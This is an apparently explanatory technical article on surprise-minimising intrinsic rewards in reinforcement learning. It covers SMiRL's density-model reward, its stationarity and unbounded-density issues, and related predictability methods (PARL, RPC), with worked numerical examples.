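# Surprise-minimising intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning and its behaviour in multi-agent settings

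## Reinforcement learning, surprise and intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. In most applications a designer decides what earns reward, such as points in a video game or distance covered by a walking robot. Surprise-minimising intrinsic motivation replaces or supplements that reward with a quantity the program computes from its own experience. The program keeps a statistical model of what it has encountered so far, and its intrinsic reward rises when events match the model and falls when they do not. This reward can be calculated without specifying a task. When several such programs share an environment, each also has to predict the others' behaviour.

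To work out what such a reward encourages, one needs some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a small amount of information theory.

### Agents, environments and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action* and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) formalises this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

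*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a small grid world that illustrates these terms. Two cells of the three-by-three grid are walls, leaving seven open cells and a single passage through the centre between the grid's two halves. An agent starts in a corner and has ten time steps to reach a goal cell. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its five actions are up, down, left, right and stay. One time in ten, a randomly drawn action replaces the chosen one, so the same action in the same cell can have different results. The agent receives −1 for each step before it reaches the goal, +10 when it first reaches it, and nothing after that.

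A *policy*, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action a in each state s. One run through the ten steps is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. An agent that spends three steps on the way and then arrives has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7, while one that wanders for all ten steps gets −10. Because of the random slips, a policy determines only the average return, and learning means changing the policy to raise that average. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below one, so that the sum stays finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps ahead counts as about 5.9.

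So far the agent has known its state. Often it receives only an *observation*, which depends on the state but may be noisy or incomplete. This is called *partial observability*. In the grid, the sensor reports the true cell half the time and a randomly picked open cell the other half. The random pick is sometimes the true cell, so the report is right with probability 4/7, or about 57%. An agent with such a sensor needs memory. Jordan and Kamgarpour trained two agents in this grid and varied how much of the recent past each policy could use. The agents' combined return stalled near −19 with only the latest reading. It reached about 5.15 with the latest two readings and the action between them, and about 5.32 with three readings, averaged over eight runs.

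### Several agents and equilibrium

Modelling two agents in one grid requires a more general framework, the *Markov game*. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the rewards and the next state may depend on the combined actions of all the agents. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953. In the grid, both agents have to get through the passage. They move independently and can occupy the same cell, but each loses 5 points instead of 1 for every step they do so outside the goal.

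Freeze one agent's policy, and the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which its companion is one more moving part of the environment. The policy that does best in that problem is a *best response*. A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, let V_i(π_i, π_−i) be agent i's expected return when it follows π_i and the others follow π_−i. Equilibrium then requires

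V_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_−i)

for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i′.

The crossing is easier to analyse as a single decision, without slips, in which each agent either goes or waits. An agent that goes alone loses nothing, and an agent that waits loses 1 point for the extra step. If both go at once, each loses 4, the difference between −5 and −1. It is an equilibrium for one agent to go and the other to wait, since the waiting agent would lose 4 instead of 1 by going, and the going agent would lose 1 instead of nothing by waiting. This gives two equilibria, and each agent prefers the one in which the other waits. In a third equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 1/4. An agent that goes then loses 4 × 1/4 = 1 point on average, the same as by waiting, so neither can improve by changing alone. This equilibrium is stable in that sense even though both agents expect to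 lose a point, whereas only one does in the other two.

According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, finite discounted Markov games always have at least one equilibrium and may have several. Chen and colleagues note that computing one is intractable in general, and that a straightforward learning method needs data on every combination of actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations per state and ten agents have nearly ten million. A common shortcut is to have each agent pursue its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* reports that if such learners converge during play, they have reached an equilibrium, but until then each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Hu and Wellman (2003) instead built equilibrium into the learning rule in *Nash Q-Learning for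 General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They proved that their rule converges under certain restrictions and tested it on a pair of two-player grid games.

### Surprise, entropy and wrong models

In ordinary speech surprise is a feeling. In information theory it is a number that depends on an event and on a model. If a model gave probability q(x) to an event x, and x then happened, the *surprise* (or *surprisal*) is

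surprise(x) = −log₂ q(x),

in units of bits. An event that the model held certain carries 0 bits, an event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The logarithm makes surprises add where probabilities multiply: two independent events of probability 1/2 have a joint probability of 1/4 and a joint surprise of 2 bits.

Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a model that has this right. Heads carries −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits and tails carries −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. The average over many flips is the *entropy* of the coin:

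H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. When the agent is in a known cell of the grid, a correct report from the noisy sensor carries 0.81 bits and each of the six possible wrong reports carries 3.81 bits. The sensor's entropy is 2.09 bits, compared with 2.81 bits if it picked among the seven cells uniformly at random.

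What if the model is wrong? The events still occur with their true probabilities p, but the surprise at each comes from the model's probabilities q. The average is then the *cross-entropy*, H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x). For the same coin under four models, with figures rounded:

| Model's probability of heads | Surprise at heads (bits) | Surprise at tails (bits) | Average surprise (bits) | Excess over entropy (bits) |
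|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 2.54 |

The overconfident model, at 0.99, does better than the correct one on nine flips out of ten and still comes out worse on average, because tails costs it so much. No wrong model can beat the correct one in the long run. The excess in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), and the three quantities fit together as

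H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

D is never negative because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z. Setting z = q/p gives −D × ln 2 = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0, with equality only when q and p agree everywhere.

An agent rewarded for low surprise can increase its average reward by reducing either term of this sum. It can correct its model, which reduces D and leaves the coin unchanged, or it can act on the world to replace the coin with a more predictable one, which lowers H(p). A coin that lands heads 99% of the time, for example, has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

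Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives surprise in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Changing the unit multiplies every surprise by the same constant, which does not change the best policy when surprise is the only reward. If the designer combines surprise with another reward, their relative weight must be rescaled to compensate.

### Rewards that an agent computes for itself

A *task reward* is the reward that the designer attaches to the job to be done. An *intrinsic reward* depends on the agent's own experience or model, whether or not the job gets done. The two can appear together. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as

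r = r_task + η r_intrinsic,

where the designer may shrink the weight η as training goes on. They also point out a danger in the mixture. An intrinsic reward that never fades changes the problem, and the policy that is best for the sum may not be best for the task.

Designers have used surprise both as a reward and as a penalty. Rewarding surprise is a way to make an agent explore. In some tasks, reward is so rare that an agent acting more or less at random never receives any, and so has nothing to learn from. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of −log P_φ(s′ | s, a), where P_φ is the agent's learned model of which state s′ follows action a in state s. The model predicts badly in states the agent has seldom visited, so the bonus draws the agent towards them. On their simulated control tasks, a standard learning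 algorithm had a median score of zero without a bonus and did well with this one, although in one task, driving a car up a hill, a random bonus was enough.

With the sign reversed, the agent earns more reward for events that its model predicted. In *SMiRL* (Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) reward an agent with log p(s), where p is a *density model*, a running estimate of how likely each state is. They argue that realistic environments are already disruptive and that staying stable in them takes skill. Which sign is more useful therefore depends on the environment. According to *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoiding surprise works best where entropy is high, and seeking it works best where entropy is low.

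Rewarding surprise and penalising it can lead to opposite behaviour, without either agent doing a useful task. Suppose an agent can repeatedly flip any of three coins whose odds it knows: one is fair, one lands heads 90% of the time, and one has two heads. An agent rewarded for surprise will always flip the fair coin, which gives 1 bit of surprise per flip. An agent penalised for surprise will always flip the two-headed coin, which gives 0 bits.

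### Four questions for any reward based on surprise

Before an agent can minimise surprise, its designer has to specify what the surprise is about, whose surprise it is, which model defines it, and what period it covers.

The event could be the state, the change from one state to the next, the observation, or the action of another agent, and one of these can be predictable while another is not. If the grid had no slips, an agent standing still in a known cell would have a perfectly predictable state, with 0 bits of surprise, but its noisy sensor would still produce 2.09 bits per step on average. The agent would already earn the maximum reward for predictable states, but it could earn more reward for predictable observations by moving to a cell where the sensor is more reliable, if there is one.

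It also matters whose surprise enters the reward. At the crossing, an agent that has settled on waiting can predict its own move with certainty, so the move carries 0 bits of surprise for that agent. The same move carries 1 bit for the other agent, which gave waiting a probability of one half. A designer could put either number into either agent's reward, and the resulting games would differ.

In the coin table, the same coin produces from 0.47 to 3.00 bits per flip, depending on the model. Models also differ in whether they learn. A designer can fix in advance which observations the agent expects (a *preference prior*), and the agent then has to change the world to match those expectations. If the agent instead fits the model to its own history, the model comes to predict whatever the agent happens to do, so repetition alone makes a habit less surprising.

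The period over which an agent adds up surprise determines whether a surprising detour is worth taking. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. Building brings unfamiliar states at first, but life inside is calm afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying outside brings 3 bits of surprise per step, building takes four steps at 5 bits each, and living indoors brings 1 bit per step. After n steps, the total is 3n bits for staying outside and 20 + (n − 4) bits for building. The two are equal at n = 8, so an agent that looks fewer than eight steps ahead stays outside. There is also a choice of how much past experience the model learns from.

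The two methods with opposite signs also give different answers to these questions:

| Method | Surprise at what | To whom | Under which model | Over what past experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and Sastry | The next state, given the present state and action | The agent itself | A learned model of transitions | A memory of transitions that carries over between rounds of training |
| Berseth and colleagues, basic version | The state reached | The agent itself | A density model of states | The current episode only |

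Turning round the sign of one reward would therefore not produce the other.

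## What a reward for familiar states pays for

SMiRL rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the current episode. Berseth and colleagues derive this reward from the broader aim of keeping the agent's *state entropy* low. State entropy is the entropy of the distribution of states an agent visits, regardless of their order. It is low for an agent that spends nearly all its time in a few states and high for one that divides its time evenly among many.

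### From state entropy to a reward

Let d_t(s) be the probability that an agent with a given policy is in state s at step t. The entropy of the state at that step is H(d_t), and the aim is to make the sum of these entropies over the episode as small as possible. The agent cannot calculate this sum, because d_t describes what would happen over many runs and the agent observes a single state at each step. It can, however, fit a density model to the states it has met so far. Write p_{t−1} for the model fitted to everything before step t. The coin table showed that average surprise under a model equals entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so

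E[−log₂ p_{t−1}(s_t)] = H(d_t) + D(d_t‖p_{t−1}) ≥ H(d_t).

Adding up the steps gives the bound on which SMiRL rests:

Σ H(d_t) ≤ Σ E[−log₂ p_{t−1}(s_t)].

The right-hand side is the total surprise the agent should expect. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will push it down if each step pays

r = log₂ p_{t−1}(s_t),

the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the state before the agent reached it.

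The bound is tight when every divergence is zero, which means the model matches the true distribution of states at each step. Early in an episode, the model lacks the data to match it. Even with plenty of data, the model can match the distribution only if it stays the same from step to step, because the model pools all past states. For example, if an agent alternates between two rooms on a fixed timetable, the entropy at every step is 0, since the time step determines which room the agent is in. But the pooled model gives each room a probability of about 1/2, so the agent's surprise is about 1 bit per step.

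The derivation also assumes that the model does not depend on how the current episode has gone, which is false when the model is fitted to that episode. Suppose each episode begins in one of four sealed rooms, chosen with equal probability, and the agent can never leave. Across many episodes, the state has an entropy of 2 bits at every step. Within any one episode, the agent keeps observing the same room, so its surprise falls towards zero and the total soon drops below the sum of the per-step entropies, for which it was supposed to be an upper bound. If the model also scores the first state, expected total surprise still cannot fall below the entropy of the whole sequence of states, but this is a weaker guarantee. In this example that entropy is only 2 bits, because the first room determines all the later states. SMiRL therefore rewards sameness within an episode, and an agent can settle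 in a different place each time without losing reward.

### The price of a shelter

The earlier shelter example assumed fixed costs for life indoors and outdoors. Under a density model that learns, those costs change at every step. Suppose the agent can observe five views, namely four kinds of weather outdoors and the inside of a shelter. After t observations, the model gives each view the probability

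p(view) = (count + 1) / (t + 5),

where the count is the number of times the view has occurred in this episode. Adding 1 to each of the five counts leaves a view that has never occurred with a small probability instead of none.

The agent spends ten steps outdoors and sees each of the four kinds of weather 2.5 times on average. One more outdoor view then has probability 3.5/15 and gives a reward of −2.10 bits. The inside of the shelter has probability 1/15 and gives −3.91 bits. The table compares two agents, one that enters the shelter at this point and stays there, and one that remains outdoors.

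| Step after the first ten | Probability of the shelter view | Reward inside (bits) | Reward outdoors (bits) | Total inside (bits) | Total outdoors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | −3.91 | −2.10 | −3.91 | −2.10 |
| 2 | 2/16 | −3.00 | −2.09 | −6.91 | −4.19 |
| 3 | 3/17 | −2.50 | −2.09 | −9.41 | −6.28 |
| 4 | 4/18 | −2.17 | −2.08 | −11.58 | −8.36 |
| 5 | 5/19 | −1.93 | −2.08 | −13.51 | −10.44 |
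| 10 | 10/24 | −1.26 | −2.06 | −20.90 | −20.78 |
| 11 | 11/25 | −1.18 | −2.06 | −22.09 | −22.84 |

From the fifth step, an agent in the shelter gets more reward per step than one outside, but its total reward catches up only at the eleventh. An agent that always picks the highest immediate reward never goes in. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total catches up only at the sixteenth step, and with γ = 0.8 it never does.

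The time the agent has already spent outdoors also matters. Under this model, the inside view gives the higher reward once the agent has spent more than a third as long inside as it had spent outside. This happens on the fifth step indoors after ten steps outdoors, and on the thirty-fifth after a hundred, so an agent that is going to use a shelter does best to find it early.

Berseth and colleagues point out that an action changes both the agent's state and the model that will score its later states. The best policy may therefore visit an unfamiliar state to make it familiar, rather than always choosing the state that is most probable now.

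For the counting model, the return over a whole episode has an exact form. Multiply the probabilities of all the views in an episode of T steps. The denominators are always 5, 6, 7 and so on up to T + 4, and a view that occurs n times contributes the numerators 1, 2, …, n. Total surprise is therefore

log₂ [ (T + 4)! / (4! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! × n₅!) ],

where n₁ to n₅ are the final counts. The order of the views has dropped out, and the return depends only on how unequal the counts are. For an episode of twenty steps, with the outdoor steps shared equally among the four kinds of weather, the totals are as follows.

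| Steps in the shelter | Steps outdoors | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 41.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 13.4 |

An agent that has always stayed outdoors gets less reward if it tries the shelter for a few steps, because the short stay adds a fifth view to its experience without making that view common. Staying in the shelter permanently would give it far more reward, but a learning algorithm that improves a policy by small changes can have trouble finding that policy.

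### Making a moving reward stand still

The agent's reward inside the shelter rose from −3.91 bits on the first visit to −1.18 on the eleventh, though the view had not changed. If the agent's state is only the current view, its reward changes for reasons it cannot observe. The problem is no longer a Markov decision process, and the usual proofs that learning converges do not apply.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) illustrates the difficulty using a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. If an agent does not know whether a step is odd or even, the reward seems to change at random and the agent cannot act on the difference. Adding this information to the state makes the reward a fixed function again.

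SMiRL applies this remedy to the density model by giving the policy the *augmented state* (s_t, θ_t, t), where θ_t stands for the model's current parameters, which are the five frequencies in the shelter example. The policy also needs the time step t because it determines how far one more observation will move the model. Seeing a view again raises its share from 0.50 to 0.67 if it made up one of two observations so far, but only to 0.505 if it made up fifty of a hundred.

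With all three components in the state, the agent can use θ_t to compute the reward for any next state, and can then use t and that state to compute the updated model. The update rule is the same at every step, so the problem is again a Markov decision process. Berseth and colleagues conclude that any convergent algorithm can be expected to reach a near-optimal solution. This does not guarantee that neural networks will converge, since they can fail to do so even on stationary problems.

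The drawback is a larger state space. After ten steps in the shelter example, there are 1,001 possible combinations of counts instead of five views. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, who extend the method to rewards based on visit counts and rewards for high surprise, accept this drawback because they hypothesise that neural networks generalise across a large set of states more easily than they learn from a changing reward. They also observe that the program already has the extra inputs, since it uses them to calculate the reward.

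*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) keeps the reward stationary in another way. It divides training into windows, freezes everything that defines the reward at the start of each window, and updates it only at the next boundary. Its reward is of a different kind from SMiRL's, but SMiRL's density model could be frozen in the same way. If the program froze the model after the tenth step, the reward for each visit to the shelter would stay at −3.91 bits until the window closed, and planning ahead within that window would not make the shelter worth entering. The augmented state also keeps the reward stationary, but it lets the agent plan for how its own behaviour will change the model.

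### The algorithm step by step

The basic procedure, as Berseth and colleagues set it out in 2019, alternates between running an episode and improving the policy.

1. Initialise a policy π_φ, typically a neural network with parameters φ, and choose an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train it.
2. Begin an episode by drawing a starting state s₀. Create a history D₀ that contains only s₀.
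3. Fit the density model to the history, which gives the parameters θ_t.
4. Draw an action from π_φ(a | s_t, θ_t, t).
5. Let the environment move to the next state, s_{t+1}.
6. Pay the agent r_t = log p_{θ_t}(s_{t+1}).
7. Add s_{t+1} to the history and return to step 3, until the episode is over.
8. Give the states, model parameters, time steps, actions and rewards to the learning algorithm, which updates φ. Throw the history away and return to step 2.

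The program must calculate the reward before it adds the new state to the history. Otherwise the state would be counted in estimating its own probability, and its surprise would be too low. In the shelter example, the surprise of the first view of the interior would be 3.00 bits instead of 3.91.

The density model starts afresh in every episode, which Berseth and colleagues liken to a new lifetime, while the policy keeps improving across episodes. An agent can therefore learn to enter a shelter even when its current density model has no data from it, because the policy has been trained on many earlier episodes in which the interior was surprising at first and then became familiar.

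Step 8 can use any learning algorithm. For video games, Berseth and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. For simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly in limited steps.

When states are discrete, the reward at each step is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so each further step either lowers the agent's total reward or leaves it unchanged. If losing a game ended the episode, an agent could get a higher total by losing quickly. In the Tetris experiments, the board resets when the stack reaches the top, but the episode and the history continue. The agent therefore still has to predict states after it loses, including the one produced by the sudden reset.

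### What counts as order

The designer chooses the state representation that the density model scores. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that this choice strongly influences behaviour and suggest that designers could use it to specify tasks, by including some kinds of observation and leaving out others.

In the shelter example, the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on what its sensor registers. If the camera is replaced with a sensor that only distinguishes "outdoors" from "indoors", there are two possible views, and the formula becomes (count + 1)/(t + 2). After ten steps outdoors in changing weather, staying out has probability 11/12 and a surprise of 0.13 bits, while going in has a surprise of 3.58 bits. The storm no longer adds surprise because the sensor does not register it. If the agent keeps its camera but the shelter has a large window, each kind of weather produces its own indoor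 view. Moving in then replaces four varying views with four others that are less familiar, so the agent has nothing to gain from the move, although the building protects it just as well.

The choice of what to include in the state is less visible in simulated robots, but it matters just as much. In Berseth and colleagues' experiments, the humanoid's state consists of its joint rotations and limb speeds, without its position along the ground. A robot that walks with a steady gait therefore keeps producing similar states. If the state also included position, each stride would take the robot to a place it had not been before, and standing still would produce less surprise than walking.

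The reward also depends on how the state represents time. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the SMiRL reward to energy pricing. Each state is a full day of energy consumption, and the density model has a separate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each hour. Suppose a building always uses 1 unit in each of twelve night hours and 5 in each of twelve day hours. Under the hourly model, every day is completely familiar. If the state were a single hour's consumption, with one Gaussian for all hours, consumption would have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the agent could increase its reward by flattening the daily cycle.

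The form of the density model imposes a further idea of order. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues describe the board as a grid of cells that are either filled or empty, and give each cell i a probability θ_i of being filled, equal to the fraction of past boards on which it was. The reward adds up the cells as if they were independent:

r = Σ [ s_i log θ_i + (1 − s_i) log(1 − θ_i) ],

where s_i is 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one. A cell that is always empty costs nothing as long as it stays empty, and a cell that is filled half the time costs 1 bit either way. Now take two cells that are each filled half the time but always match. Together they have an entropy of 1 bit, because one reveals the other, yet the independent model charges 2. It pays the agent for keeping individual cells constant and nothing for keeping them consistent with each other.

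*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* refines the grid by giving each type of object its own layer, so each cell has separate probabilities of containing a wall, the player, and so on. Swapping one object for another in the same cell therefore counts as a change, which it would not if the grid recorded only whether the cell was occupied.

### Surprise in a learned code

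Treating cells or pixels as independent describes camera images poorly. If the camera shifts slightly, many pixel values change although the scene is essentially the same. Berseth and colleagues therefore tried a version of SMiRL that represents images with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the code. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

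The program passes every state of the episode through the encoder and fits a separate Gaussian to each dimension of the resulting codes. The reward is the log-density of the new state's code under those Gaussians. Their means and spreads are part of the policy's augmented state and reset with each episode, as before. The autoencoder needs more data than one episode provides, so its parameters carry over between episodes, and the program retrains it at the end of each one on all the states collected so far.

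The augmented state was meant to make the problem stationary, but this version loses that property. The encoder keeps changing during training and has too many parameters to be an input to the policy, so an identical episode can earn a different return later. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that this version is not Markovian, but report that this does not harm their results. They point out that several established methods for rewarding novelty also have changing rewards.

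Measuring surprise in latent space also weakens its link to state entropy. If the encoder maps four different images to the same code, an agent that cycles through them evenly registers no surprise, even though the images have an entropy of 2 bits. Low surprise in latent space means that the features the decoder uses to reconstruct images are stable. These tend to be features that affect many pixels, which may not be the ones a designer cares about. For example, a small warning light may matter more than the colour of the sky but contribute far less to the reconstruction error.

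### Densities have no ceiling

With discrete states, the highest possible reward is 0 bits, for an event to which the model assigned probability 1. Joint angles, pixel intensities and latent codes are continuous, so the model assigns them a probability *density*, which can be greater than 1. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has a peak density of 1/(σ√(2π)), which grows without limit as σ approaches 0.

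If the model matches the true distribution, the average reward for one continuous quantity is −log₂ σ − 2.05 bits. This is −2.05 bits for σ = 1, +1.27 for σ = 0.1, +4.60 for σ = 0.01 and +7.92 for σ = 0.001. Every tenfold reduction in σ adds log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, however narrow the distribution already is. These gains add up across quantities. Berseth and colleagues reduce each frame of their VizDoom games to 10 × 13 pixels, so a tenfold reduction in σ for all 130 pixels would add about 432 bits to the average reward at every step.

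The agent can earn more reward by making an already steady quantity steadier, and a tenfold improvement earns the same reward wherever it occurs. Reducing the tremor of a stationary joint from 0.01 to 0.001 earns as much as reducing the sway of the whole body from 1 to 0.1. If steadying the joint is easier, the reward directs the agent's effort there. Sensor noise limits these gains in a physical robot, but a simulator without noise has no such limit.

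The narrow model also gives small departures from the mean a large penalty. With σ = 0.001, a reading only 0.01 from the mean is ten standard deviations away, and its surprisal is about 72 bits higher than that of a reading at the mean. The penalty for a small slip can therefore exceed everything an agent gains by otherwise behaving well.

For continuous states, the appendix by Berseth and colleagues gives the reward, up to a constant, as

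r = −Σ [ log σ_i + (s_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²) ],

where μ_i and σ_i are the sample mean and standard deviation of quantity i in the history. It states no minimum for σ_i. The formula cannot work without one. At the first step the history holds a single state, every standard deviation is 0, and the expression calls for the logarithm of zero and a division by zero. The trouble returns whenever some quantity, such as a pixel in a dark corner, has not changed since the episode began.

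The Tetris formula has a related problem, in that its reward can fall to minus infinity. If a cell has been empty on every board so far, its θ_i is 0, and the reward is minus infinity when a block first lands there. Adding 1 to the counts, as in the shelter formula, prevents this. For a Gaussian, the usual fix is to replace σ_i² with a minimum variance whenever it falls below that minimum. A minimum σ of 0.01 would cap the reward at 5.32 bits per quantity.

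The floor is a design decision because it sets the scale below which further steadiness no longer increases the reward. If it is too low, the agent's return may depend mostly on suppressing tiny fluctuations, and if it is too high, the model treats states that differ in important ways as equally familiar. The right value also depends on the units, since a floor of 0.01 means a centimetre when the program records positions in metres and a tenth of a millimetre when it records them in centimetres. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* rescales rewards by subtracting their running mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps them in a range that a neural network can learn from. Rescaling does not replace a floor, because a narrower distribution still gets a higher reward than a wider one, and rescaling cannot fix a reward that is already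 infinite.

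## Familiar states, predictable changes and preferred states

Researchers use "minimising surprise" for three aims, each of which takes its probabilities from a different model. For example, an agent that alternates between two rooms on a fixed timetable has a surprise of about 1 bit per step under SMiRL's density model, which measures how familiar each state is, even though its next room is never in doubt. If the aim were predictable changes, the same agent would have no surprise. If the aim were preferred states, its surprise would depend on whether it was built to be in those rooms.

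| Aim | Surprise at one step | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar states (SMiRL) | −log₂ p_{t−1}(s_t) | Density model, fitted to the states visited so far |
| Predictable changes | −log₂ P(s_{t+1} ∣ s_t, a_t) | Transition model, fitted to what follows each state and action |
| Preferred observations (active inference) | −log₂ p̃(o_t) | Preference prior, fixed in advance |

With accurate models, an agent's average surprise is the state entropy if it seeks familiar states, and the *transition entropy* if it seeks predictable changes. Transition entropy is the entropy of the next state given the current state and action. If the agent seeks preferred observations, its average surprise is a cross-entropy, because the preference prior describes what the agent should observe, which may differ from what it does observe.

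### Agents whose next step is easy to predict

A robot working among people is safer if they can tell where it will go next. With this in mind, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise an agent for the *entropy rate* of its path,

h = lim (1/T) H(s₀, s₁, …, s_T) as T → ∞,

which is the average number of bits of new uncertainty that each step adds. In a Markov decision process, it equals the entropy of the next state given the present one, averaged over the states the agent visits. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), maximises the discounted task reward minus k × h, where the designer chooses the weight k.

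They illustrate the difference from SMiRL with an agent that alternates between two rooms but occasionally stays in one particular room for an extra step. If the chance of staying is 1%, its state entropy is still 1.00 bit, but its entropy rate is only 0.04 bits.

The next state can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the policy is. The entropy rate includes both kinds of uncertainty, so a penalty based on it changes in a given state whenever the policy does. Jarne Ornia and colleagues avoid this by penalising the transition entropy, which depends only on the state and action. In a grid where every move succeeds, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step and a transition entropy of 0. The average transition entropy never exceeds the entropy rate, and the two are equal when the policy is deterministic. Some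 deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible average transition entropy, and it must also have the lowest entropy rate, since no policy's entropy rate can be below that minimum. This result does not cover a learning algorithm that stops at a random policy that is only locally optimal.

In practice, a neural network predicts the next state, and the logarithm of its squared error serves as a proxy for the entropy. A perfectly regular region that the network has not yet learned can therefore be penalised as heavily as a random one. If the task reward is also averaged over time instead of discounted, the combined reward becomes r + k log P(s′ | s, a), where the second term is Achiam and Sastry's exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

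Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method in two small grids. In the first, a safe path led around a slippery area that spun the robot in a random direction with probability 0.35. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, crossed the slippery area, while PARL agents consistently went around it. In the second grid, PARL agents gave up a little reward to switch off moving obstacles before setting out.

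On a simulated highway, PARL agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k = 1, the average return was 20.9, compared with 18.9 for PPO. This difference is small relative to the variation between episodes, but the standard deviation fell from 6.7 to 2.1. Episodes lasted longer because the agents avoided collisions, while reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71. At a roundabout, which was the main source of unpredictability, the agents instead drove through at high speed.

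A large k can reduce performance on the task. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO averaged a return of 2,459, while PARL with k = 0.5 averaged 1,204. The average log squared error fell from 0.80 to −5.00, which corresponds to prediction errors about eighteen times smaller. Episodes also became longer, but the robot moved within only a tiny range of heights and angles.

### Paying for unpredicted information

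Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, reach a related penalty by limiting how much information a policy takes from its sensors. A lane-keeping system may receive millions of bits from a camera, they note, but it needs only a few about the car's position in its lane. In their method (RPC), an encoder φ turns each state s into a code z, and the policy acts on the code alone. A second model, m, predicts the next code from the present code and action. The reward becomes

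r + λ [log₂ m(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) − log₂ φ(z_{t+1} | s_{t+1})],

where λ is the price of one bit. If the encoder always gives the same code to the same state, the second logarithm is 0 and the penalty is simply the agent's surprise at its next code. For example, a code that distinguishes eight equally likely positions would cost 3 bits at every step if each observation were compressed separately. If m gives the true position a probability of 1/2, the cost is 1 bit, and if the position is certain it is 0. The agent can therefore save bits by predicting better, by leaving details out of its code, or by going where prediction is easy.

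Unlike PARL, RPC lets an agent leave out details. If a screen in the corner shows random pictures that do not matter to the task, an RPC agent can give them all the same code and watch them without penalty. A PARL agent whose state includes the screen still receives a penalty for every unpredictable picture.

The driving results resemble PARL's. Policies with fewer bits overtook less and left longer gaps to the car ahead, because the number of bits used rose when another car came within 15 metres. With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, RPC had a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a recurrent network that could remember past observations and about 530 for methods that compressed each observation separately.

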